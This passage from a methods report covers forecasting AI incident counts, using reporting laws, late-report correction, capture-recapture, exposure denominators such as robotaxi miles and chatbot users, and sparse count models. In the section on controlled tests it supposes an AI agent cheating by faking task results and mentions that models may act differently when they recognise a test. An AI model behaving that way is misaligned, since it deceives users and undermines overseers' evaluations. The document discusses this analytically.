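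Companies also decide how much of this material to publish. Ten days before the Axios report, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which models behave contrary to their developer's intentions. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Both changes could add OpenAI incidents to public databases in 2027 even if its models behave as they did in 2026. A forecast by model family could therefore easily make the developer that discloses incidents most readily look like the most dangerous.

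### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could raise ρ and make it steadier. But the laws passed so far cover only part of the field, start on different dates and include few provisions for publishing the reports.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | From when | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system | No duty to publish |
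| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | Individual reports stay confidential, with yearly aggregate figures from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 2027 | No duty to publish |

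California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's law, before it adopted California's definition, applied only to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Few events are likely to meet either state's threshold, so neither law will provide enough reports for a monthly series.

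Article 73 has a much wider reach, but it won't apply for at least another year. The 2026 amendments postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty covers no systems until those rules apply. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

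The Article 73 data will also have gaps, because systems already on the market in December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them later (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Coverage will therefore grow for years as new products replace old ones, and so will the number of reports.

Medical devices are another exception. Article 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits reports about these devices under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. If an AI diagnostic device injures a patient, the case won't appear in the Article 73 figures. Comparing sectors using those figures would therefore make AI in health care look safer than it is.

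Legal deadlines limit only part of the delay, since a provider may learn of an incident long after it happened. Providers can also file an incomplete first report and correct it later, so early counts by cause or severity may change.

When a reporting duty takes effect, the number of recorded incidents can jump without any change in harm. Suppose an industry has 200 serious incidents a year and 5% of them reach a database through the press, adding ten entries. A new law then puts 40% of incidents on the public record, and the database gains 80 entries. A model that treats the increase as growth in risk will predict another steep rise the year after, though the true number stayed at 200.

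A forecaster can allow for a jump in reported incidents under a new reporting law by giving the model a separate baseline from the date the law takes effect. This works only if nothing else changed on that date, because the model can't separate a change in reporting from a change in actual incidents. Keeping the old press-based count running beside the official one for at least a year helps. If the official count jumps while the press count stays flat, the law is a more likely cause than a real rise in incidents. If the authorities never publish their reports, the public databases may hardly change.

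### Correcting for late reports

Nowcasting starts with a table that sorts past incidents by the month they happened and by how long they took to appear in the database. The figures here are invented and show the database as it stood at the end of June.

| Month of incident | Entered the same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
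| February | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| March | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| April | 7 | 6 | 4 | not yet known | 17 |
| May | 5 | 5 | not yet known | not yet known | 10 |
| June | 6 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | 6 |

The totals seem to show a steep fall after March, but the later months are incomplete. If no entry takes more than three months, January to March are complete and have 60 incidents between them. Editors entered 18 of the 60 in the same month, 18 a month later, 15 after two months and nine after three. The cumulative shares are 30%, 60%, 85% and 100%. This is the estimated delay distribution, and it gives a simple correction:

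estimated final count = count so far / share normally recorded by now

May has ten recorded incidents. Normally 60% of a month's incidents have been recorded after this long, so the estimated total is 10 / 0.6, or about 17. The same correction gives 17 / 0.85 = 20 for April and 6 / 0.3 = 20 for June, which removes most of the fall in the recorded counts.

The estimates for recent months are much less certain than those for older ones. Even if the 60% is exactly right, the 90% range for May is roughly 12 to 23 from chance alone. For June, one more entry would raise the estimate by more than three.

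Scaling fails when the count so far is zero, because zero divided by any share is still zero. Early counts of zero are common in a cell that averages two incidents a month. If two incidents happened in June and each had a 30% chance of being on record by the end of the month, there is a 49% chance that neither would be. The formula would then give an estimate of zero, with no indication of uncertainty.

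A better method for small counts starts from the rate the forecaster expected and updates it. Suppose earlier experience suggests two incidents a month, and the forecaster gives it the same weight as one full month of data. June has no reported incidents so far, and because only 30% of its incidents would normally have been reported by now, it counts as 0.3 of a month. The updated rate is (2 + 0) / (1 + 0.3), or about 1.5 incidents a month. The other 70% of June's incidents would normally still be unreported, so the estimate of those still to come is 0.7 × 1.5, or about 1.1. In a cell this small, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption, so the forecaster should state it.

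Abraham and colleagues applied delay corrections to two groups of AI incidents. For autonomous vehicles, the average delay between an incident and a press report was 170 days. The curve they fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulls up the average. They corrected the latest six months of data because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. But under their fitted curve, about 18% of delays are longer than six months, so the correction may be too small.

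Reporting delays can change greatly over time, as they have for deepfake incidents. Before 2019, reports often came several years late, as people rediscovered old cases. Since 2021, the median delay has been one day, and 97.7% of incidents have been reported within four months. A correction for late reports based on the whole history would inflate recent counts far too much, so Abraham and colleagues used the newer delays and limited the correction to a factor of five. A single deepfake entry in the latest month could still represent as many as five incidents.

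These delays run from the event to the press report. The delay between the press report and the database entry can be longer. Many of the older events that the AI Incident Database added in mid-2026 came from deliberate searches, which may never be repeated on the same subject. Forecasters should leave out entries found this way when estimating the normal delay.

Estimating delays from all recent entries together also makes reporting look faster than it is, because an incident from last month can only be in the database if it was reported within a month. The table avoids this error by using only the months that are complete.

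Nowcasting estimates E × λ × ρ, the number of records a month will eventually have. Incidents that nobody ever reports don't enter the delay distribution, so nowcasting doesn't correct for them.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists have a method for estimating a population that they can't count in full. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. The same arithmetic works for two lists of incidents:

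estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both lists

Suppose list A has 100 incidents, list B has 80, and 40 are on both. List A contains half of list B's incidents, which suggests that it contains half of all incidents. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The two lists together have 140 incidents, so 60 would be missing from both.

The inference depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that an incident on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor aren't independent, because both depend on the news. Both will probably include a front-page story and miss an incident that no journalist covers.

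In an extreme example, the press covers 200 of 1,000 real incidents, and each of two databases picks up a random half of those 200 and none of the other 800. Each database then has 100 incidents, and about 50 are in both, so the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out four-fifths of the real total. The MIT tracker could not serve as a second list, because it takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database.

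Matching errors, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If an analyst fails to recognise ten of the 40 shared incidents in the first example, perhaps because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Differences in definition also raise the estimate, because the OECD's list includes hazards that could never qualify for the other list, which makes the overlap look too small.

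Two sources with separate origins, such as insurance claims and press reports, would be a better choice. Social media posts are less independent of press reports than they look, because a story that spreads widely online is likely to attract reporters. The matplotlib episode, for example, entered both the Loss of Control Observatory and the AI Incident Database. With three or more lists, statistical models can allow for some kinds of dependence between pairs, but adding lists can't show how many incidents had no chance of appearing on any of them.

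### What counts alone can't settle

Even with complete data on exposure, no duplicates and no late entries, a forecaster can't separate the incident rate λ from the reporting fraction ρ. Ten records from 50 million tasks fit two incidents per million with a reporting fraction of 10%, four per million with 5%, or one per million with 20%. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Any given count is equally likely under all three explanations, so another ten years of counts wouldn't help to choose between them.

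Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are easier to estimate than levels, but this holds only while ρ, the share of incidents that get recorded, is stable. If ρ rises by 20% a year while the number of real incidents stays constant, the recorded count will be about 2.5 times as high after five years.

The recorded total can show a misleading trend even when the reporting fraction in every sector is stable. Suppose a database records half of transport incidents and 5% of recruitment incidents. In the first year, 20 real incidents in transport and 80 in recruitment produce 10 + 4 = 14 records. In the second year, 40 and 60 produce 20 + 3 = 23. The recorded total rises by 64% although the real total stays at 100, and reconciliation would carry this error into the reconciled forecasts.

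Separating the incident rate λ from the reporting fraction ρ requires information from outside the counts. Mandatory reports can provide it if they are public, and so can an audit that checks a random sample of a system's conversations or decisions for harm. Without either, a forecaster can at least state how much ρ may have changed. For example, if the recorded count doubled and ρ may have changed by anything from halving to doubling, the number of real incidents could be anywhere from unchanged to four times as high. A forecaster who can't narrow that range should forecast recorded incidents and label the forecast that way.

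## Turning counts into rates

If the expected number of recorded incidents is E × λ × ρ, where E is exposure, λ is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and ρ is the share of incidents that get recorded, then dividing by E leaves λ × ρ, the expected number of recorded incidents per unit of exposure. Growth in use alone can't change this rate, but a change in press interest can, because it affects the share of incidents that get recorded. A system with 60 recorded incidents in 40 million tasks has twice the count of one with 30 in 10 million, but half the rate (1.5 per million tasks compared with 3).

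### Exposure in a count model

Dividing each month's count by that month's exposure and fitting a simple trend line to the resulting rates gives every month the same weight, regardless of how much data it contains. Two incidents in 1 million miles and 200 in 100 million both give a rate of 2 per million miles, but the 95% range is about 0.2 to 7.2 in the first case and 1.7 to 2.3 in the second.

Count models avoid this by leaving the count as it is and putting exposure on the other side of the equation:

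log(expected count) = log(exposure) + predictors

Taking exponentials of both sides gives:

expected count = exposure × exp(predictors)

The term exp(predictors) is the rate. The term log(exposure) is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of estimated. At a given rate, doubling the exposure therefore doubles the expected count. Suppose a system causes 2 recorded incidents per million tasks, and over a year the rate falls by 10% while use grows from 50 million tasks to 80 million. The expected count rises from 2 × 50 = 100 to 1.8 × 80 = 144, and the exposure term accounts for the rise.

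Fixing the exposure coefficient at 1 assumes that incidents grow in proportion to exposure. If a company starts in easy settings and expands into harder ones, incidents will grow faster than that. A forecaster can check the assumption by estimating the coefficient instead. A value well away from 1 suggests that the newer exposure is riskier or safer than the old, or that the denominator is a poor measure of opportunity for harm. In a short series, exposure usually rises steadily over time, so the check may not separate the effect of exposure from a time trend.

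### Robotaxi miles

Miles driven are one of the best denominators available for any AI system. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, publishes its mileage and crash rates by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. For crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, Waymo's rate is 0.29 and the human benchmark is 1.61.

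The human benchmark for injury crashes is based on police reports, which miss an estimated 32% of these crashes, so it is corrected using a reporting fraction ρ of about 0.68. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would fall to 74%. The estimate of ρ comes from insurance data and a national phone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

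These rates are averages over Waymo's whole driverless history, so they change slowly. Three months earlier, Waymo gave an injury-crash rate of 0.71 per million miles over 220.6 million miles. The two sets of figures imply about 156 crashes by March and 183 by June, or 27 crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles. That is 0.53 per million miles, but with so few crashes the 95% range is about 0.35 to 0.77, which includes the earlier rate, so the apparent improvement may be chance.

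An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. To calculate it, the researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then judged that a driver would typically have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They excluded 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes in that group because those happened under human supervision, and the mileage figure, about 50 million, covered only driverless operation. Including them would have raised the rate by 39%.

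US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise (50 crashes) or Zoox (10).

Published robotaxi rates differ widely because each uses its own definition of an incident.

| Source | Incident | Miles | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Crash with a reported injury | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | 0.67 |
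| IIHS | Crash that a driver would typically report to the police | Waymo's driverless miles, 2021 to 2024 | About 1.3 |
| Abraham and colleagues | Autonomous-vehicle entry in the AI Incident Database | Autonomous miles in California, December 2020 to November 2024 | 1.67 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Crash reported to the federal regulator | Estimated US autonomous miles, 2025 | 5.4 |

Mengesha and colleagues found that federal crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They had to estimate the 2025 mileage from Waymo's own total and its share of the industry, for which they had two figures, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, depending on the figure, and both are below the 2024 rate. A change in the reporting rules is a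 more serious problem. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so some of the fall may come from crashes that they no longer had to report.

Abraham and colleagues found that the raw number of autonomous-vehicle incidents stayed flat over four years while the estimated rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. They suggest that deployment growth, rather than increasing risk, drives the counts. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so a slope at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The data included only 39 incidents over the 48 months, and the researchers fitted a straight line to monthly rates instead of using an offset. They also divided incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone, so expansion in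 other states could add incidents without adding to the miles counted.

Even an accurate mileage figure may be the wrong denominator for some purposes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, so total miles suit a city regulator. An insurer covering passengers would want to count rides, or miles with a passenger on board. If the share of empty miles rises, passenger injuries per total mile will fall even if each ride is as dangerous as before.

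### Users, conversations and tokens

An incident rate for chatbots could use several denominators, but companies publish little about the most useful ones. User numbers are the easiest to find. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million that December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. But these numbers don't measure how much each person uses the chatbot, which may be one question a week or hours every day.

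The number of conversations tracks opportunities for harm more closely than the number of tokens does, especially if a company reports how many conversations concern a risky subject. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measure computing work. An agent that spends hours on one programming task may use as many tokens as thousands of short chats. If agents tripled a company's token use and the number of harmful chats stayed the same, harmful chats per token would fall by two thirds even though chats were no safer.

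The suicide and self-harm example shows how much a forecaster has to assume. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up ChatGPT's weekly users by its share of chatbot web traffic. They then assumed that 18% of users were in the US and applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%. OpenAI published that figure once, in October 2025, but the researchers used it for every month of both years. Google had published no equivalent for Gemini as of May 2026. The estimated threefold rise in exposure therefore reflects only growth in users and would miss any change in how often people bring such problems to a chatbot.

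The rate of harmful conversations is the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 0.15% cancels out because Mengesha and colleagues multiplied exposure by this share to get harm, then divided harm by exposure. The 33% for 2025 is an average of the three figures, weighted by the number of conversations. If the 8% held, a forecast for 2026 that started from 33% would be about four times too high.

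### GitHub stars for deepfakes

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software as a stand-in. They counted the stars, which are public bookmarks, on eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Since old tools fall out of use, they depreciated each star by half every 24 months. The resulting index entered their model as an offset:

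log(expected incidents) = log(star index) + time + time² + media interest

The media term, based on Google searches for "deepfake", is meant to capture changes in the fraction of incidents that get reported. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121).

The denominator is questionable because a star shows interest rather than use, and one person with one copy of the software can make thousands of videos. The index also omits commercial apps and websites. Publicity can increase both stars and reported incidents, so dividing by stars may hide some of the growth in harm.

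The index's scale is also a problem. Abraham and colleagues rescaled it to run from 10 to 100, so its highest value is always ten times its lowest. An offset assumes that incidents rise in proportion to exposure. If the stock of tools grew a hundredfold, the offset would account for only a tenfold increase, and the rest would appear as a change in risk.

From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average. The researchers leave open whether risk had really returned to normal or the index had grown faster than the incidents. They found a lasting rise in adjusted risk from about 2022, and a similar break appeared when they changed the half-life to 6 or 12 months. The result therefore depends less on the depreciation rate, but every version still relies on stars.

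### SORT and the option to abstain

A forecaster needs some way to decide when a denominator is too weak to use. Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework called SORT, which begins by fixing four parts of the question:

- Subject: who or what is at risk, or the group of systems or conversations under study
- Opportunity: what exposes the subject to harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period

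In the chatbot case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support about suicide or self-harm, the risk event is a harmful response, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The subject and opportunity define exposure, so the analyst has to choose a denominator before looking for incidents.

The framework then grades the evidence for harm and exposure in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source. In tier 2 the analyst combines partial sources, and in tier 3 experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and abstains. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines confidence in the result.

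If the evidence is good enough, the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure determine which of four trajectories the case follows.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The chatbot case was labelled Mitigating, with medium confidence, even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The label describes the rate, so a reader who saw only the label could easily think the harm was shrinking.

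Mengesha and colleagues give this result a 59% probability, which is a more cautious estimate than it looks. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, the rate falls in about 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. Their method subtracts the second figure from the first, divides only the remaining 68% among the trajectories, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The simulation also draws errors in harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. An overestimate of exposure would therefore inflate both figures and largely cancel out of the rate.

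Mengesha and colleagues declined to estimate a rate for deepfake investment scams, a harm for which a star index might look tempting. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached. The researchers thought it more likely than not that exposure was growing faster than harm. They also declined to estimate a rate for wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. They measured exposure there as the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology, but their data ended in 2020 and their estimates for 2025 ranged from 25% to 56%.

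Abstaining on the rate doesn't prevent a forecast of recorded incidents, which needs no denominator.

### Rates from controlled tests

Controlled tests solve the denominator problem because testers know how many times they ran each model. They can also inspect every run, which removes most of the uncertainty about reporting. And they know which model they tested, a detail often missing from incident reports.

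OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm conversations show how much such rates can differ between versions of a model. Mengesha and colleagues used those tests to estimate rates of 60% for GPT-4o, 20% for GPT-5 as released in August 2025, and 8% for GPT-5 after an update that October. GPT-5's rate fell by more than half between the two versions, although the model's name stayed the same. A single rate for a model family would therefore depend mostly on which version people were using, and it could change sharply after an update.

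A test rate is not an incident rate. Consider a test of how often an AI agent cheats, for example by faking the result of a task. Many tasks in ordinary use offer little opportunity to cheat, and cheating doesn't always cause harm. The two rates are related roughly as follows:

incidents per task = share of tasks with an opportunity × cheating rate given an opportunity × share of cheating that causes harm

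If 1% of real tasks offer an opportunity to cheat, a model cheats on 4% of those, and 5% of the cheating causes harm, there will be 20 incidents per million tasks. These numbers are invented. A test could measure only the cheating rate, but the other two rates affect the result just as much. They also vary with deployment level, since a hospital that checks every output will catch cheating that would go unnoticed with an unsupervised agent.

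Differences in use can even reverse the ranking of models. A model that cheats on 1% of its opportunities will cheat on 0.2% of all its tasks if 20% of them offer an opportunity. A model that cheats on 10% of its opportunities will cheat on only 0.1% of all its tasks if 1% of them offer one. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. And if a test has only a few scenarios, repeating them will reveal little about behaviour in others.

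Test rates are more useful as a predictor in the count model, alongside the offset for real use. The model can then be used to estimate how strongly, if at all, test results predict recorded incidents.

### Why rates don't add

Counts from separate categories add up to a total, but rates don't. The rate for a group is the average of its members' rates, weighted by exposure:

group rate = (E₁λ₁ + E₂λ₂ + …) / (E₁ + E₂ + …)

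Waymo's benchmarks, for example, give the injury crash rate for human drivers in each city. Multiplying that rate by Waymo's mileage in the city gives the number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| City | Million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 |
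| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 |

The overall rate is 3.77 crashes per million miles, which is 1,024 crashes divided by 271.3 million miles. The sum of the five rates, 20.84, has no meaning, and their simple average, 4.17, is too high because it gives Atlanta as much weight as Phoenix.

The overall rate also changes when the mix of exposure changes. If Waymo had driven 20 million of its Phoenix miles in San Francisco instead, the overall benchmark would be 4.12, even though each city's benchmark stayed the same. The overall rate can even fall while the rate in every category rises.

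Reconciliation should work on counts because counts add up in the same way every year, whereas the weights that combine sector rates into an overall rate depend on each year's exposure, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a forecaster expects 40 million tasks at 2 incidents per million in one sector and 10 million tasks at 6 per million in another. That gives 80 and 60 incidents, or 140 in total. If a separate model for the total leads the forecaster to revise the counts to 86 and 64, the total becomes 150. Dividing by exposure then gives sector rates of 2.15 and 6.4 per million and an overall rate of 3 per million.

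A rate that covers several sectors requires a common unit of exposure. Robotaxi miles and chatbot conversations can't be meaningfully added, so a forecast covering both sectors can give a total incident count but not an overall rate.

Future exposure may be harder to forecast than the rate. The federal robotaxi data show 1,021 crashes in 2025. A forecaster who knew the 2025 rate exactly but assumed no growth in mileage from 2024 would have predicted about 310, too low by a factor of 3.3. A forecaster who knew the 2025 mileage but kept the 2024 rate would have predicted about 1,760, too high by a factor of 1.7.

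Count forecasts should include uncertainty about exposure. Suppose the central forecast is 100 incidents, and the estimates of the rate and exposure are accurate to within factors of 1.3 and 1.5 respectively, each with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the expected count is about 62 to 162. Treating exposure as known would narrow the range to 77 to 130. Chance variation in the number of incidents widens both ranges a little.

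Errors in exposure often affect many cells at once, because a boom in AI use raises exposure in most sectors. If ten equally large cells each have an independent error of 25%, the error in their total is only about 8%, but if they all share the same error, it stays at 25%. A simulation can account for this by drawing one set of exposures for each possible future and using it twice, first to generate the counts and then, after reconciliation, to turn them back into rates.

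## Splitting incidents into categories and forecasting each one

A forecaster first sorts past incidents into categories, one for each combination of sector, model family and deployment level, and then estimates an incident rate for each category. Many incident records lack at least one of these three labels, so they are hard to sort. Most categories have had few incidents or none, which makes their rates hard to estimate.

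### The grid

The example grid of ten sectors, eight model families and four deployment levels has 320 cells. People also need subtotals, such as all incidents in health care, or all incidents involving one model family in general release. Adding an "all" option to each category gives the number of cells, subtotals and totals together:

(10 + 1) × (8 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 495 series

The incident grid has a grouped structure, meaning that its categories cross and each cell belongs to several subtotals. The cell for one model family in general release in health care belongs to three: that family in health care, general release in health care, and that family in general release. In a tree, the simplest kind of hierarchy, each series has one parent, as when a city is in one region and the region is in one country. If a forecaster arranged the cells as a tree, with model families listed under each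 sector, the forecasts could add up within every sector while the forecast for a model family still differed from the sum of its cells.

Retail sales data have the same structure on a larger scale. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2026) uses the M5 dataset, which covers daily sales of 3,049 products in 10 Walmart stores. These sales can be totaled by store and state, and also by product department and category. M5 has 30,490 series at the finest level, each with nearly 1,950 days of data.

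Incident databases contain much less data. At its 2026 pace, the AI Incident Database adds about 525 incidents a year. The table below shows how often each series would have a month with no incidents, assuming a Poisson distribution and 500 incidents a year spread evenly over the grid.

| Series | How many | Incidents per month in each | Months with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 41.7 | Almost never |
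| One deployment level | 4 | 10.4 | Almost never |
| One model family | 8 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| One sector | 10 | 4.2 | 2% |
| Family and level | 32 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Sector and level | 40 | 1.0 | 35% |
| Sector and family | 80 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Cell | 320 | 0.13 | 88% |

At 0.13 incidents a month, a cell has one incident about every eight months. Counting by quarter helps a little, but 68% of cell-quarters would still have no incidents.

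Real incidents cluster in a few categories, so the other cells are even sparser. If a fifth of the cells had four-fifths of the incidents, each of the remaining 256 cells would average one incident every 31 months. Sector labels in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* are about as uneven. Of 268 labels, 82 are for information and communication, while six of the 18 categories have three or fewer labels each.

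Merging databases still leaves too few incidents per cell. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, merged the duplicates and got 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, an average of 28 per cell. Even if each cell's incidents were spread evenly over the 128 months, about 80% of cell-months would be empty.

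### Incidents that don't fit one cell

Of all the labels, databases record deployment level least well. The MIT classification in the AI Incident Database classifies timing only as pre-deployment, post-deployment or other. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment. At 500 incidents a year, that would be 10 a year across the 80 cells at the internal testing level, or an average of one per cell every eight years.

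A classification scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more detailed. It includes a question on whether the system was deployed or sold to users, answered "maybe" if there is too little information. It also has questions on four kinds of test, run by developers or users in controlled or operational conditions. A forecaster could treat a developer's controlled test as internal testing and a test in operational conditions as limited release. But none of these questions separates general release from use in critical operations.

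Coarser cells are usually more practical. Merging the four deployment levels into "before release" and "after release" halves the number of cells to 160. Dropping deployment level altogether leaves 80 cells and 99 series. Doing that and counting incidents quarterly gives an average of 1.6 incidents per cell and cuts the share of empty periods from 88% to 21%. A forecaster can keep the deployment-level label in the dataset and restore the finer split if reporting improves.

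Sector labels are easier to get, but not every source has them. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database had no field for the sector or name of the application. AIAAIC has fields for both, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The AI Incident Database relies on separate classification schemes for this information, and the 268 sector labels in CSET's scheme cover at most a small part of the database's nearly 1,700 incidents.

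A forecast by model family needs a separate field in incident records for the underlying model. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, it may be unclear who is responsible, because one company may have trained the model, another may have built the chatbot, and the hospital deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded providers and deployers separately, but didn't link incidents to the suppliers of an underlying general-purpose model. They also chose not to rely on the databases' own labels. In one case, the AI Incident Database lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they exploited. The evidence needed to identify the model is often missing, because public databases lack the activity logs and system details that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes as essential for finding causes.

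#### Two models or two sectors

Some incidents belong in more than one cell. Counting them in full in each cell would make the cells add up to more than the total. Fractional assignment avoids this by splitting each incident equally among its cells. An incident that involves two model families adds 0.5 to each, and one that involves two families and two sectors adds 0.25 to each of four cells.

Fractions keep the totals right but don't suit count models, which require whole numbers. They also make the counts look too steady. If a cell gets half of each of 10 expected incidents, its count averages 5 with a variance of 2.5, whereas the variance in a Poisson model would be 5. A better method is to assign each shared incident to one of its cells at random, fit the model, and repeat this perhaps 50 times. The combined forecasts then include the uncertainty about where the incidents belong.

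Some categories overlap too much for either method. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each incident on 13 types of harm, and one incident can cause several. Type of harm can become a fourth dimension of the grid only if someone picks a main harm for each incident.

#### Unknown models

Incidents with no identifiable model need their own category. Adding "unknown" as a ninth model family increases the grid to 360 cells and 550 series, but leaving these incidents out would distort the trend. Suppose a database has 100 incidents a year, and the share with an unknown model falls from 60% to 30% because reporters start asking which model was involved. Incidents with a named model then rise 75%, from 40 to 70, even though the total number of incidents hasn't changed.

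Deepfake tools are much harder to identify than chatbots, whose names users can see on the screen. Dividing the unknown incidents among the named families in proportion to their known counts assumes that every family is equally likely to be identified, so it would attribute to chatbots some incidents that image and video generators caused.

#### New and retired families

A new model family's zero incident count before launch doesn't show that it is safe. Zambon and colleagues describe the same problem in sales data, where products not yet on sale create an artificial period of growth in the totals. Their model therefore includes the number of products that have already had a sale.

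The simplest rule for incident counts is to treat the quarters before a model family's launch as missing. A family with two incidents in the two quarters since its launch has averaged one a quarter. Including six earlier quarters as zeros would reduce the average to 0.25.

Retirement is less abrupt. A company can switch off a model on a fixed date, but people may keep using copies of an open-weight model for years, and reports of old incidents will keep arriving. A forecaster should reduce the family's exposure as use declines and forecast zero new incidents only when nobody can run the model.

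### Models for sparse counts

The Poisson distribution is the natural starting point. It needs only the average rate, λ, and gives the probability of k incidents as:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Under a Poisson model, a cell that averages 0.13 incidents a month has an 87.8% chance of none in a given month, 11.4% of one and 0.8% of two or more. The model assumes that incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate, so the variance of the count equals its mean.

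Forecasting methods that assume a normal distribution do badly with such small counts. Abraham and colleagues fitted one such model, ARIMA, to the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. It forecast 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% range of −0.9 to 2.5. They acknowledge that the negative values are an artefact and recommend count models for estimating probabilities.

#### Negative binomial

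Counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows, because the underlying rate changes from month to month. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a dispersion parameter, α:

variance = mean + α × mean²

If a sector averages four incidents a month, the chance of ten or more in a month is 0.8% under a Poisson model and 7.5% under a negative binomial model with α = 0.5. The chance of a month with no incidents also rises, from 2% under the Poisson model to 11% under the negative binomial.

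In a single cell, the choice between the Poisson and negative binomial models makes almost no difference. With a mean of 0.13 and the same α, the variance is 0.138 under the negative binomial and 0.13 under the Poisson, and the chance of an empty month is 88% under both. We therefore can't tell from one cell's data whether the extra variation exists. Abraham and colleagues found something similar with autonomous vehicles, where the variance was only 1.2 times the mean and the negative binomial fitted barely better than the Poisson. For deepfakes, which are far more common, they used α = 1.5. At the 13.2 incidents a month recorded in 2025, that implies a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 3.6 under a Poisson model.

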